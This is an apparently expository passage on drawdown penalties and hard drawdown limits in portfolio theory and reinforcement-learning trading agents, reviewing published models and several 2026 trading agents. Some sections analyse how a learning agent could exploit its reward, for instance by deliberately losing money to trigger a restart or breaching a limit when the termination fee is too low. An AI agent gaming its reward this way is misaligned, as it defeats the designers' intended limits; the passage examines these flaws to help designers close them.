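The number v is at least 1 and solves ((1 − γ₂) × v^(γ₁ − 1) − (1 − γ₁) × v^(γ₂ − 1)) ÷ (γ₁ − γ₂) = W ÷ M.

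Suppose interest is 2%, the risky asset returns 6% with 20% volatility, the investor withdraws 5% a year, the death rate is 4% (an expected 25 more years of life) and the threshold is 80% of the peak. Then δ is 0.02, γ₁ is 0.637 and γ₂ is −3.137. For a running peak of 100, the formulas give these positions:

| Wealth | Amount in the risky asset | As a multiple of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
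| 99 | 14.4 | 0.15 |
| 95 | 24.9 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 28.2 | 0.31 |
| Just above 80 | 28.0 | 0.35 |
| Just below 80 | 331 | 4.14 |
| 60 | 248 | 4.14 |

When the investor falls below the threshold, they borrow about 251 points and raise the position almost twelvefold. Above the threshold, waiting incurs no penalty, but a loss brings the penalty closer. Below it, the penalty accrues at the same rate however deep the drawdown is, so the investor wants to get back above the threshold quickly, and a further loss matters only because it makes recovery harder.

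The best position is (μ − r) ÷ σ² times the ratio of slope to curvature of the expected drawdown time as a function of wealth. The slope is the same on both sides of the threshold, but the curvature drops by a factor of almost 12 where the charge begins, which makes the best position jump.

The running peak does not cause this jump. If the threshold were fixed at 80 points, the investor would hold 0.36 times wealth above it and 4.14 times wealth below it. An investor who only wanted to avoid ruin would hold 0.36 times wealth at every level.

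### Why exposure falls to zero at the peak

The running peak matters most at the top of the table. The expected time in drawdown depends on the ratio of wealth to peak, which is already 1 at the peak. A gain leaves the ratio at 1 because the peak rises too, but a loss lowers it. A new high of 110 would also raise the threshold from 80 to 88. The investor therefore holds no risky assets at the peak, so withdrawals reduce wealth and the account never reaches a new high.

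To replace the withdrawals on average, the investor would need to hold 75% of wealth in the risky asset. Above the threshold, the position never exceeds 35%, so the account shrinks on average until it reaches the threshold. If the investor held only cash, the account would take 7.4 years to fall from 100 to 80, and the investor would have about a 26% chance of dying before then. Under the best strategy, an investor who starts at the peak expects to spend 5.2 of the remaining 25 years in drawdown.

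Few designers would want a trading agent that avoids new highs. A return term in the reward gives the agent a reason to seek them, but a heavy drawdown penalty can still bias it towards avoiding them near the peak. This behaviour also depends on withdrawals. Angoshtari and colleagues expect that an investor who withdraws a constant amount would accept new highs once wealth is close to the level at which interest covers the withdrawals.

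### Drawdown relative to a benchmark

Fund managers are often held accountable for falling behind an index rather than for losing money. Sekine and Wunsch (2026), in *Minimizing Benchmark-Relative Drawdown Duration via Occupation Time Penalization*, divide the fund's wealth by the value of a benchmark and measure drawdown from the highest value of that ratio. The manager minimises the discounted time that this relative drawdown spends above a threshold, but can't copy the benchmark exactly, perhaps because the fund isn't allowed to hold some of the benchmark's assets.

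Their solution starts from the growth-optimal portfolio, which maximises the average growth of log wealth. A multiplier β sets how far the manager moves from the benchmark's risks towards that portfolio. At the relative peak, β is 0, so the manager tracks the benchmark as closely as possible. β stays below 1, the growth-optimal level, until the drawdown reaches the threshold. Past the threshold, β is constant at 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is above 1. Here p is the positive exponent in the discounted value of recovering, (relative wealth ÷ its threshold level)^p.

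For β to stay below 1 before the threshold, some permitted portfolio must have positive average log growth relative to the benchmark. The formula past the threshold requires p to be below 1, which means that some permitted portfolio must have an average relative growth rate above the discount rate.

The same formula fits the investor who withdraws 5% a year. The growth-optimal position is 1 times wealth and the exponent is 0.758, so the position in drawdown is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.758), or about 4.14 times wealth. In drawdown, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the average of wealth to the power 0.758, which is much less cautious than maximising the average logarithm of wealth.

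Sekine and Wunsch simulated 5,000 paths of 24 years each. The benchmark held two assets in equal shares, but the manager could trade only the first asset and cash, with a weight between 0 and 2 on the asset. With a 10% threshold, about 70% of paths under the optimal strategy spent at most 40% of the time in drawdown, compared with fewer than 20% when the manager kept all wealth in the first asset.

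That comparison favors the optimal strategy. The growth-optimal weight in this market is 2.47, so much of the improvement may come from borrowing to buy a profitable asset rather than from adjusting to the drawdown. A constant weight of 2 would have been a more informative baseline. The simulated prices also follow the model's assumptions exactly, and the manager knows the average returns, which real managers have to estimate.

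### How a position limit removes the jump

Solving Sekine and Wunsch's equations for the simulated market with a 20% threshold gives a weight of 0.75 at the relative peak and about 1.04 just before the threshold. Past the threshold, the manager would choose a weight of about 3.7, but the limit caps it at 2, so the weight still jumps, but by less.

A weight limit of 1 removes the jump. The manager already wants a weight slightly above 1 just before the threshold, so the limit binds on both sides and the weight stays at 1. Sekine and Wunsch prove more generally that exposure is continuous whenever the same limit binds immediately before and after the threshold. A limit of 1 is too tight to satisfy their condition on p in this market, but solving the recovery problem separately also gives a weight of 1.

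Brinker (2021), in *Minimal Expected Time in Drawdown through Investment for an Insurance Diffusion Model*, studies an insurer that earns premiums, pays claims and can invest in shares. The insurer minimises the discounted time that its drawdown, measured in points, exceeds a critical size. The best investment changes steadily with the drawdown up to the critical size and is constant past it.

Brinker has to limit the amount invested for the problem to be well defined. The insurer's surplus can fall below zero without ending the problem, and a deeper drawdown does not increase the current penalty. Without that limit, the insurer could make its surplus fluctuate so violently that it returned to the critical level almost at once. The model's equations imply that the constant investment is at one end of the permitted range.

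### Trying never to reach the threshold

The jump in optimal exposure depends on a penalty that continues after the account crosses the threshold. *Optimal Investment to Minimize the Probability of Drawdown* (Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young, 2015) considers a fund that invests to minimise its chance of ever reaching the threshold. The problem ends if the fund reaches it, so the fund never has to recover from a drawdown past that point.

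If the fund lasts forever, the best amount to hold in the risky asset is 2 × (payout − interest on current wealth) ÷ (μ − r). Suppose it pays out 3 points a year and the returns are as before. At a wealth of 150, interest covers the payout, so the fund is safe and holds none of the risky asset. It holds 10 points at a wealth of 140, 50 points at 100 and 60 points at 90. The fund takes more risk as its wealth falls, but its position changes gradually.

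This formula contains neither the running peak nor the threshold, so two funds with wealth of 90 and peaks of 100 and 110 hold the same position, provided neither has reached its threshold. Although the score depends on the running peak, the fund can invest optimally without observing it. The fund also accepts new highs, because it can become permanently safe only by growing to 150.

Adding a constant death rate to the problem with constant withdrawals changes the optimal exposure. In *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Drawdown under Constant Consumption*, Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young (2016) find a critical value of the running peak. An investor whose peak is above this value lets the account grow to the safe level, while one whose peak is below it cuts exposure to zero at the peak and never sets a new high.

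A new high raises the drawdown threshold but also brings the safe level closer. When the safe level is far away, the investor does better to avoid setting a new high, since death may come before a drawdown does. With a death rate of 4%, an investor with 100 points who only wanted to avoid ruin would hold 20.7 points of the risky asset, compared with the immortal fund's 50. An investor who wanted to avoid drawdown and whose peak was below the critical value would hold even less.

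Minimising the chance of drawdown before death is mathematically the same as minimising the discounted value of a one-time penalty for reaching the drawdown threshold. The discount factor can therefore determine whether an agent with this goal grows its account or keeps it below an old peak.

### Large positions and losing bets

A position of 4.14 times wealth makes money on average, although it looks like gambling. The risky asset earns 4 percentage points more than cash, so a larger position has a larger expected gain. In the case with 5% withdrawals, wealth in drawdown grows by an average of 13.5% a year after the withdrawals.

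The typical result is much worse than the average because a few very large gains raise the average. With exposure of 4.14 times wealth, the account's volatility is 83% a year and its median path falls by about 19% a year. The spread of outcomes therefore resembles that of a long-shot bet, but the expected return is positive.

In drawdown, the investor takes a larger position when the risky asset is less profitable. If the asset earns only 1 percentage point more than cash, the investor holds 14.1 times their wealth in it, and the median account would lose about 98% in a year, although wealth still grows on average. As the asset's advantage over cash shrinks towards zero, the best position grows without limit, because the investor is using the asset mainly for its volatility.

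The same investor turns down long shots from outside the market. The step penalty on its own would make the score convex below the threshold, but the expected total charge has a different shape:

| Wealth | Expected years in drawdown | Years saved by the last 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | |
| 20 | 18.9 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 14.7 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

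Each additional 20 points reduces the expected time in drawdown by less than the previous 20, so the score is concave in wealth. An agent at 70 with one decision left and a step penalty of 40 accepts a bet with a 10% chance of winning 30 points and a 90% chance of losing 5. The continuous trader refuses the same bet because it raises the expected time in drawdown from 9.3 to 9.6 years. Even at fair odds, the bet would raise it to 9.4 years.

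The investor can refuse because the market already offers a better way to recover. Below the threshold, the chance of getting back to 80 before death is (W ÷ 80)^0.758, which is 80% from a wealth of 60. Continuous trading spreads the benefit of a possible recovery over every level of wealth, which smooths the step into a concave curve.

The concave envelope plays the same role for scores that depend only on final wealth. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) replaces an investor's non-concave utility with its concave envelope. *Portfolio Optimization under Convex Incentive Schemes* (2011) applies this method to managers whose bonuses make their pay convex in the fund's value, and finds that they may put the entire fund at risk. So a concave value function is poor evidence that an agent trades cautiously.

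### Position limits make outside gambles attractive

A limit on positions restricts the investor's own way out of a drawdown. With a limit of L times wealth that binds below the threshold, the chance of recovering before death becomes (W ÷ 80)^p, where p solves

(−0.03 + 0.04L) × p + 0.02 × L² × p × (p − 1) = 0.04.

The table shows the effect on an investor with a wealth of 60. The last column concerns an outside bet that raises wealth to 80 if it wins and lowers it to 40 if it loses, so the bet is fair when the chance of winning is 50%.

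| Position limit (times wealth) | Exponent p | Chance of recovering before death | Lowest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 80% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 77% | 51% |
| 1 | 1.69 | 62% | 44% |
| 0.35 | 9.3 | 7% | 7% |

The score changes from concave to convex at a limit of 1.75, where wealth in drawdown grows on average at the death rate of 4%. This corresponds to Sekine and Wunsch's condition that relative growth must exceed the discount rate. Below that limit, the investor accepts bets that lose money on average. With a limit of 1 and wealth of 20, the investor would take any bet with more than a 9.7% chance of restoring it to 80, even if losing meant ruin. Without a limit, the chance would have to be above 35%.

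Limiting the position to 0.35 times wealth removes the jump, but it leaves the investor with little hope of recovery and a strong preference for long shots. Position limits therefore only partly solve the problem unless they cover everything the agent can trade, including options and highly volatile shares.

An agent can even bet against a profitable asset if it is allowed to short much more of the asset than it can hold. Suppose Brinker's insurer breaks even on its insurance business, which has a volatility of 1 point a year, and discounts the future at 5%. Shares return 4% a year with 20% volatility, and the insurer may hold up to 10 points of shares or short up to 100. When the drawdown is 10 points beyond the critical size, the discounted value of recovery is 0.44 with the largest holding and 0.75 with the largest short position, where 1 would mean immediate recovery. The insurer prefers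 the short position, although it loses 4 points a year on average, because it has ten times the volatility.

### Deadlines and trading costs

With a constant death rate, the expected time remaining never changes, so the best position depends only on wealth and the peak. With a fixed deadline, it also depends on the time left. *Non-Concave Utility Maximization with Transaction Costs* (Qian and Yang, 2023) discusses an investor who wants only to reach a target by a set date. If the return term is small, a step penalty on the final drawdown gives an agent below the threshold nearly the same goal.

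Without trading costs, and with a risky asset that earns no more than cash, the best position follows a formula by Sid Browne:

target × φ(Φ⁻¹(wealth ÷ target)) ÷ (σ × √time left)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on that curve. The formula ignores interest. For an agent with a wealth of 70, a target of 80 and an asset with 20% volatility, it gives the following positions:

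| Time left | Amount in the risky asset | As a multiple of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82 | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 285 | 4.1 |
| 1 trading day | 1,307 | 18.7 |

In every row, the agent has an 87.5% chance of reaching 80 and otherwise loses everything. With less time left, it needs a larger position to get the same spread of outcomes. An agent still below its threshold on the last day of an episode therefore has a reason to take its largest position of the year, unless the reward also counts the money it could lose.

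Trading costs stop the agent from leaving the gamble to the last moment, because the costs of a huge trade would use up much of the account. With costs of 0.1% on each purchase or sale, Qian and Yang find that the agent may build a larger position in advance than it would hold without costs, but that it trades less when wealth is very close to the target or to zero. They also prove that the concave envelope fails near the deadline. An agent just short of its target may be unable to afford the trades needed to close the gap, so the convex region returns.

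The agent may then hold a bet that loses on average. Qian and Yang find that an agent with a large short position in an asset that earns 4 percentage points more than cash may do best to keep it. For example, an agent might have a wealth of 70, a target of 100 and a short position of 500 points in an asset with 30% volatility. Ignoring costs and the deadline, it would reach either the target or zero in about 34 days and lose about 1.9 points on average. Doubling the short position cuts the time to a quarter and the average loss to about 0.9 points. The larger the position, the less the asset's average return matters compared with its volatility.

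Limits on both long and short positions can have the same result even without trading costs. Qian and Yang cite a proof by Dai and colleagues that, under such limits, the envelope method fails and the investor may short profitable shares or trade right up to the limit. In these examples, the score depends only on whether the agent reaches its target and has no return term to discourage such bets.

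## Hard drawdown limits and forced stops

A designer can forbid drawdowns beyond a set limit instead of penalising them. The limit sets a floor at a fixed fraction of the running peak, and the agent may take only positions that keep wealth at or above that floor. With a limit of 20% and a peak of 100, the floor is 80. A new peak of 110 raises the floor to 88, and losses never lower it.

### Exposure in proportion to the cushion

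Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, solved this problem for an investor who trades continuously and cares about long-run growth. The investor should hold risky assets in proportion to the cushion, which is wealth minus the floor. The table uses a peak of 100, a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 2.

| Wealth | Cushion | Exposure | Exposure as a share of wealth |
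|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 22% |
| 82 | 2 | 4 | 5% |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Under a hard limit, the position shrinks to zero as wealth approaches the floor, so an investor who trades continuously never crosses it. A step penalty leads to almost the opposite behaviour. The investor studied by Angoshtari and colleagues invests little above the threshold and borrows heavily below it, because a step penalty, unlike a hard limit, allows the investor to fall below the threshold and recover.

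Grossman and Zhou also show that the investor's exposure tends to rise when wealth is close to the floor, because the cushion grows on average and exposure grows with it. At the peak, a gain also raises the floor, which limits the increase in exposure. If wealth goes from 100 to 101, the floor moves to 80.8 and exposure rises by 0.4 points, but if wealth falls to 99, exposure drops by 2 points. Grossman and Zhou conjecture that this reluctance to add risk could create "resistance" in a market approaching an all-time high.

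Cvitanić and Karatzas extended the rule to several risky assets in the mid-1990s by linking the problem to one without a drawdown limit. Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, generalised the link to many more markets and to floors that are not a fixed fraction of the peak. Their result gives a formula for the multiplier in the standard model, where the risky asset has an average return μ and volatility σ, and cash earns r:

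multiplier = (μ − r) ÷ σ² ÷ (α + ρ × (1 − α))

Here α is the floor as a fraction of the peak and ρ is the investor's risk aversion, which is 1 for an investor who maximises the average logarithm of wealth. If the asset earns 8 percentage points more than cash with 20% volatility, a floor of 80% gives a multiplier of 2 for an investor with a risk aversion of 1, and 1.11 for one with a risk aversion of 5. Because the floor restrains both investors, the first holds 1.8 times as much of the asset as the second, compared with five times as much without a floor.

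Cherny and Obłój's method also shows how the limit changes an account's whole path. Suppose an unrestricted account doubles from 100 to 200 and then falls back to 100. A second account has a floor at 80% of its running peak, and it invests the same share of its cushion, the amount above the floor, as the first invests of its whole balance. It rises to 114.9 and falls back to 103.4. It misses most of the rise but ends with a small gain, and its maximum drawdown is 10% instead of 50%.

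### The largest safe position

An investor who trades continuously can cut the position during a fall, but an agent that trades once a day takes the whole day's loss. With a multiplier of 2, a one-day fall of more than 50% would break the floor. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (Klass and Nowicki, 2005) shows that the rule also no longer gives optimal long-run growth when the investor trades only at intervals.

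In September 2026, Hsieh published the exact condition for a safe position in this setting. A position keeps the account within its limit under every possible return if and only if

largest possible loss on the position + trading costs ≤ wealth − (1 − limit) × running peak.

The right side is the cushion. The proof only has to consider the old floor, because if the next return takes the account to a new peak, the floor rises but the drawdown is zero, so the account is safe. If there is no new peak, the floor does not change, and wealth after the worst return must be at least that high.

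For a single asset that the agent can buy but not short, the largest safe exposure is the cushion divided by the sum of the worst fall and the cost rate. Suppose the worst possible daily fall is 12% and costs are 0.5% of the position. At a wealth of 90 and a floor of 80, the largest safe exposure is (90 − 80) ÷ 0.125 = 80 points. On the worst day, the account then loses 80 × 0.125 = 10 points and ends exactly at its floor. At a wealth of 82, the largest safe exposure is 16 points.

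With several assets, the condition depends on which returns can occur together. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 85, a cushion of 5 and no trading costs holds 40 points of shares, which can fall by 12% in a day, and 40 points of bonds, which can fall by 5%. If both can have their worst day at once, the possible loss is 6.8 points and the position is unsafe. If bonds gain 3% on the worst day for shares, and shares gain 2% on the worst day for bonds, the losses on those days are 3.6 and 1.2 points. The position is then safe, provided no other day causes a larger loss.

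Hsieh proves that if every position can lose money, every safe position equals the cushion multiplied by a position that would be safe with a cushion of 1. This form is called drawdown modulation. It suits a reinforcement-learning agent because the neural network can output a number between 0 and 1, which the program multiplies by the largest safe exposure. Every resulting position is safe, and the network can still reach every safe long position in the asset. The reward doesn't need a drawdown penalty, but the agent should observe the ratio of wealth to peak because it determines how much the agent can invest.

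Hsieh also proves that, under the same limit, the best modulated policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any policy holding a fixed share of wealth in the asset. Over two or more steps, it is strictly higher whenever the fixed-share policy makes money on average. The fixed-share policy is a weak baseline because it has to stay within the limit even if the worst return occurs at every step. With a 20% limit and the costs above, a fixed-share agent trading for 252 days could hold only 0.7% of its wealth in the asset, while the modulated agent could start with 160%.

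Hsieh ran a numerical test on daily returns from January 2015 to July 2026 for SPY and TLT, a fund of long-term US government bonds. The modulated policy had the higher estimated return at every limit tested from 5% to 60%. The simulation drew its returns from the same 2,910 days that defined the worst case, so no simulated return could break the limit.

### A neural network with a floor

In *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information* (2020), De Franco, Nicolle and Pham used neural networks to solve a version of the problem in which the investor does not know the assets' average returns. In their model, an asset can lose up to its whole value or rise without limit between trades, so the investor can't sell short or hold more in risky assets than the cushion. With a peak of 100 and a 30% limit, the floor is 70, so an investor with a wealth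 of 90 can hold at most 20 in risky assets.

For each decision, one network chooses the portfolio and another estimates its value. Both take as inputs the ratio of wealth to its peak and the current estimate of each asset's average return. Training starts with the last of the year's 24 decisions and works backwards, so the networks for each decision can use the value already learned for the next decision.

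De Franco and colleagues enforce the limit by adding a penalty to the training objective when the network's holdings exceed the cushion. They argue that a large enough penalty keeps the policy within the limit. However, a trained network can still exceed it slightly in some states. Scaling the network's output to the cushion would remove that risk.

The experiment compared two policies on 1,000 simulated years. One updated its estimates of the average returns as prices arrived, and the other kept its initial estimates.

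| | Updates its estimates | Keeps its initial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 9.34% | 6.40% |
| Average maximum drawdown | 1.53% | 6.54% |
| Worst maximum drawdown | 11.74% | 27.18% |

Both policies stayed within the 30% limit. The policy with fixed estimates invested as much as the limit allowed, while the other invested only about 10% of its wealth on average. Most of the difference in drawdown therefore comes from better information rather than the limit. The simulation also makes learning unusually easy. The first asset's average return varies between simulated years with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but its volatility is only 8%, so a policy can learn a lot about the average return from a few months of prices. Real average returns are much harder to estimate.

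### Barrier functions and estimated worst returns

Some trading systems let the learning algorithm propose any trade, then correct unsafe ones. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) does this with a control barrier function, an engineering tool that measures how far a system is from a forbidden state. In this case, the function is the drawdown limit minus the current drawdown.

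Before each trade, the program predicts how much room would be left before the drawdown limit after a bad day. If that is less than 90% of the current room, it replaces the trade with the closest one that would keep at least 90%. The program applies this correction in training and in use, and a penalty in training discourages the agent from relying on it.

The program predicts each stock's return on a bad day as its average return over the previous 20 days minus one standard deviation. Suppose the limit is 20%, the peak is 100 and wealth is 90. The account is then 10 points above its floor of 80, and the agent may lose 1 point on the predicted bad day. For a stock with an average daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%, the predicted bad return is −0.95%. The condition would allow an exposure of 105 points, which is more than the whole account, so the agent can invest all 90.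 A fall of 12% would then take the account to 79.2, below the floor. If the designer knew that a 12% fall was possible, Hsieh's condition would limit the position to 83 points before costs.

If returns are normally distributed, about one day in six is worse than the average minus one standard deviation, so an ordinary bad day is not a worst case. The 90% rule adds a large margin, because a single day's loss must be more than ten times the predicted loss to use up all the room. But the margin depends on the last 20 days. After a calm month, the predicted loss is small, so the agent can take its largest positions just before a crash.

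The condition also fails once the account is past its limit. The room left is then negative, so the condition requires the predicted drawdown to shrink. Holding cash can't shrink it, and neither can any long position if every stock has a negative predicted return. In that case, the program has no safe trade.

Orra and colleagues tested the barrier on 30 US stocks from January 2024 to September 2025. Their full system had a maximum drawdown of 18.0% and a return of 54.0%, compared with 25.9% and 53.0% without the barrier. This is encouraging evidence that the barrier reduces drawdown with little effect on return, though it comes from one market and one period. On Taiwanese stocks, the full system's maximum drawdown was 28.4%. Orra and colleagues don't state the limit they used in that test, but if it was within the 5% to 20% range they compared on US stocks, the agent exceeded it.

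Using the worst return on record instead of a standard deviation is safer but gives no guarantee, because a larger fall may come. Hsieh's data begin in 2015, so they omit 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. An agent with wealth of 90 and exposure of 80 points would have lost 16 points that day and ended at 74.

An earlier test shows that a short price record can understate the danger. Hsieh (2023), in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, set a 10% limit on an account that traded VT, a global stock fund. Hsieh took the bounds from 2019 prices, when the worst daily fall was about 2.9%, so the largest safe multiplier appeared to be 34.9. Multipliers between 8.5 and 34.9 did almost equally well on the 2019 data, and Hsieh chose 8.5 out of caution. The test began in January 2020 and included that year's crash. At 8.5, only a one-day fall of more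 than 11.8% could break the limit, whereas at 34.9 any fall larger than the worst of 2019 could have done so.

### When trading stops near the limit

A hard limit can leave an account stuck near its floor. With a multiplier of 2, an account at 82 with a floor of 80 has only 4 points in the market. If the market rises by 25% and the agent doesn't trade during the rise, the account gains 1 point. At the floor, exposure is zero and the account can recover only through interest. The limit then works like a stop-loss order, which sells after a fall and doesn't buy back.

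In the VT test, the account with the 10% drawdown limit lost 8.4% between January 2020 and September 2022, while an investor who held the fund throughout gained 10.6%. The account sold during the crash and missed the recovery, whereas the investor stayed in through a 34.2% drawdown.

Hsieh proposes restarting the account when the drawdown comes within a set distance of the limit. The program resets the recorded drawdown to zero, which makes current wealth the new peak. It also multiplies later positions by a factor that starts near 1 and falls to 0.37 by the end of the test. With restarts, the VT account gained 21.0%. In a similar test with Bitcoin and trading costs of 0.1%, restarts raised the Sharpe ratio from −0.04 to 1.52.

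Both tests cover a period in which prices fell sharply and then recovered, which is the best case for a restart. In a long decline, each restart puts more money at risk before the next fall. Suppose wealth peaks at 100, the limit is 20%, and the program restarts the account at a drawdown of 18%. The first three restarts come at a wealth of 82, about 67 and about 55. The third sets the floor at about 44, so the account can lose about 56% from its true peak without breaking its trading rule's 20% limit.

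The reported drawdowns don't show how much extra risk the VT account took. Hsieh gives a maximum of 10.00% both with and without restarts, but doesn't say whether it is measured from the true peak or the reset peak. If it is measured from the true peak, the account must have started rising almost immediately after each restart, since restarts occurred at a drawdown of about 9%. If it is measured from the reset peak, it leaves out earlier losses. A designer who uses restarts should track the reset peak for the trading rule and the true peak for reports and rewards.

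Restarts also cause a sudden jump in exposure. In the example, an account with a multiplier of 2 has about 4 points in the market just before the first restart. Just after it, the floor is 65.6, the cushion is 16.4 and exposure is 32.8 points, before the shrinking factor is applied. The jump resembles the one under a step penalty, except that it comes from the trading rule rather than the agent's choice.

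An agent trained with restarts in its environment could learn to exploit that jump, although Hsieh's policy can't because it follows a fixed formula. At a wealth of 83, the agent can hold only 6 points of the risky asset, but if it loses 1 more point, the restart lets it hold almost 33. If the asset earns 8 percentage points a year more than cash, the extra exposure earns about 2.1 points a year. An agent that maximises expected wealth would then gain by deliberately losing the point if it had more than half a year left. Letting the stored peak shrink slowly would avoid the jump, because exposure would return gradually.

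### Ending the episode for a fee

In practice, the owner of the money often enforces the limit. Cherny and Obłój note that many fund investors have a stop-loss provision. A simulator can imitate this by ending the episode when the account reaches its limit and giving the agent a fixed penalty.

The fee for a forced stop must be large enough that the agent can't improve its score by breaching the drawdown limit on purpose. Suppose the agent has a peak of 100, a wealth of 82 and a drawdown limit of 20 points. Its reward is the change in wealth minus a level penalty of 0.1 for each point of drawdown, so the penalty is 1.8 a step at its current drawdown of 18 points. If 60 steps remain and the agent holds cash, its penalties will total 60 × 1.8 = 108. If it instead loses 2 points of wealth to reach the limit, the loss and a fee of 50 lower its score by 52. The agent therefore scores 56 higher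 by breaching the limit than by holding cash.

The agent prefers this because training treats everything after the end of an episode as worth zero, which is worse than expected profits but better than expected penalties. Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 60 penalties total about 81, still well above 52.

In general, an agent gains by breaching the limit when

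fee + money lost in reaching the limit < expected cost of continuing,

where the cost of continuing is the negative of the best total reward that the agent can expect from carrying on. Good prospects reduce this cost. If the agent expected to gain 1 point of wealth a step, continuing would cost at most 0.8 × 60 = 48, and breaching would no longer pay.

The designer rarely knows the agent's prospects, but can still set a large enough fee for breaching the limit. The agent can always hold cash, so the most it has to lose by continuing is the total penalty for holding cash until the end. A fee at least that large removes any gain from a deliberate breach. At the limit, the penalty is 2 per step, so the fee could be 2 for each remaining step, or 120 with 60 steps left.

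A constant fee of 500 would be safe at the start of a 250-step episode, but it is so high that the agent refuses good bets later. Suppose the agent is at 82 and can take a bet that either wins 18 points and restores the peak, after which it will hold cash, or loses 2 points and ends the episode. The bet makes money on average if the chance of winning is above 10%.

| Fee at the limit | Score if the bet loses | Lowest chance of winning the agent accepts |
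|---|---|---|
| 50 | −52 | Any |
| 120 (2 for each remaining step) | −122 | 10% |
| 500 | −502 | 76% |

Holding cash scores −108. With a fee of 50, even a certain loss scores higher than holding cash. With a fee of 120, the agent accepts the bet only if it is at least fair, because the score is linear in wealth between the limit and the peak. With a fee of 500, the agent refuses the bet even at a 75% chance of winning.

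If the termination penalty depends on the number of steps remaining, the agent must be able to observe that number. If the training algorithm clips rewards, as Saidd's does, it also clips the penalty. With each reward clipped at a minimum of −1, an agent with 60 steps left would do better to end the episode whenever it expected an average reward below about −0.017 per step, even if the designer had set a larger penalty.

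Another solution is to stop trading but let the episode continue. When the account reaches its limit, the program moves everything into cash and keeps applying the level penalty until the scheduled end. In the example, these penalties total 120, the same as the variable fee, and the method remains correct if the designer changes the discount factor or the length of the episode. It also accounts for crashes that carry the account straight past the limit. If wealth falls to 70 instead of 80, the penalty is 3 a step instead of 2, whereas a fixed fee would be the same.

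*Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio* (Agarwal and Sircar, 2018) uses a stop of this kind. The investor wants the highest possible ratio of wealth to running peak at a set date, and stops trading permanently if the ratio falls to the drawdown limit. The investor then receives the utility of the ratio at that limit, which is the lowest possible outcome, so breaching the limit is never better than staying above it. With constant volatility, the investor gradually builds up a risky position as wealth rises above the limit and sells it near the peak.

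The size of the fee also matters less under an increase penalty or a maximum-drawdown penalty. Under either one, an agent in cash can continue without further penalty, so any positive fee is enough to deter it from deliberately breaching the limit.

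## What drawdown rewards did in recent trading agents

Researchers published several trading agents with drawdown penalties in 2026, with mixed results. One agent had about half the maximum drawdown of buy-and-hold, while another had a larger drawdown than buy-and-hold. How much the penalty contributed is unclear in both cases because the researchers did not train an otherwise identical agent without it.

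The table compares five of these agents. Four appeared above: Yerra and Allam's stock trader, DP-PPO; Duong and Huynh's PPO-HRAP; Saidd's currency trader; and Abbade and Costa's stock traders, whose simulator models how an agent's own trades move prices. The fifth, from Chistiakov and Yanovich's *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026), trades two simulated assets.

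| Agent | Drawdown penalty | Peak or drawdown in the listed state | Cap or clipping | Maximum drawdown | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yerra and Allam | 0.1 × squared drawdown at every step | No | None on the penalty | 42.5%, against 36.7% for buy-and-hold | 21, with no spread given for drawdown |
| Duong and Huynh | 0.05 × increase, more when the VIX is high | Yes, current drawdown | Limits on the weight only | 18.5%, against 34.1% for buy-and-hold | 5 |
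| Saidd | 0.05 × increase, heavier past a threshold | Ten account inputs, not itemised | Whole reward clipped to −1 to 1 | 2.3%, against 2.1% for buy-and-hold | 1, on training data |
| Abbade and Costa | Tuned weight × squared increase | No | None reported | 20% or 16%, depending on the trading costs | No spread given |
| Chistiakov and Yanovich | 0.1 × increase | Account state included | None on the penalty, but an equity stop ends the phase | 1.5 points more than an agent with the same reward | 30 |

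Four of the five penalties apply only when the drawdown grows, so they give agents little reason to take a long shot to escape a drawdown. Another part of the system, such as clipping, could still create that incentive. None of the five is a capped level penalty.

### DP-PPO and its coefficients

As printed, DP-PPO's reward at each step is

0.0001 × (change in wealth ÷ starting wealth) − 0.1 × drawdown².

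With these coefficients, the penalty is much larger than the return. The account gained 190% of its starting value over the five-year test, which adds 0.00019 to the total reward before discounting. A single day at a 4.4% drawdown subtracts the same amount. An agent that maximised this reward would keep almost everything in cash from the start, because cash has no drawdown.

The trained agent didn't do that, since its wealth nearly tripled and its maximum drawdown was 42.5%. The appendix repeats the penalty and its coefficient of 0.1 but omits the scale of 0.0001 on the return, so we can't tell from it whether the printed formula is correct.

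The program may have multiplied the gain in dollars by 0.0001 without dividing by starting wealth. If the account started with $1 million, a 1% gain would add 1 to the reward, and a day at the worst drawdown would subtract only 0.018. This fits the agent's behaviour better, but the penalty would be too weak to matter. The result is therefore poor evidence about squared level penalties in general.

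The agent trailed buy-and-hold in four of the five periods that Yerra and Allam report, including both market falls.

| Period | DP-PPO | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to February 2020 | 34.0% | 41.8% |
| March to April 2020 | −9.8% | 2.5% |
| May 2020 to December 2021 | 144.9% | 110.6% |
| 2022 | −38.9% | −29.0% |
| 2023 | 54.9% | 55.4% |

The agent's larger losses in the fall and larger gains in the recovery more likely came from holding riskier stocks than from gambling in drawdown, because the listed state omits the peak. A separate rule blocked purchases on 87 unusually turbulent days, all in March 2020 and 2022. If the agent sold in March 2020, the rule may have stopped it from buying back before the rebound.

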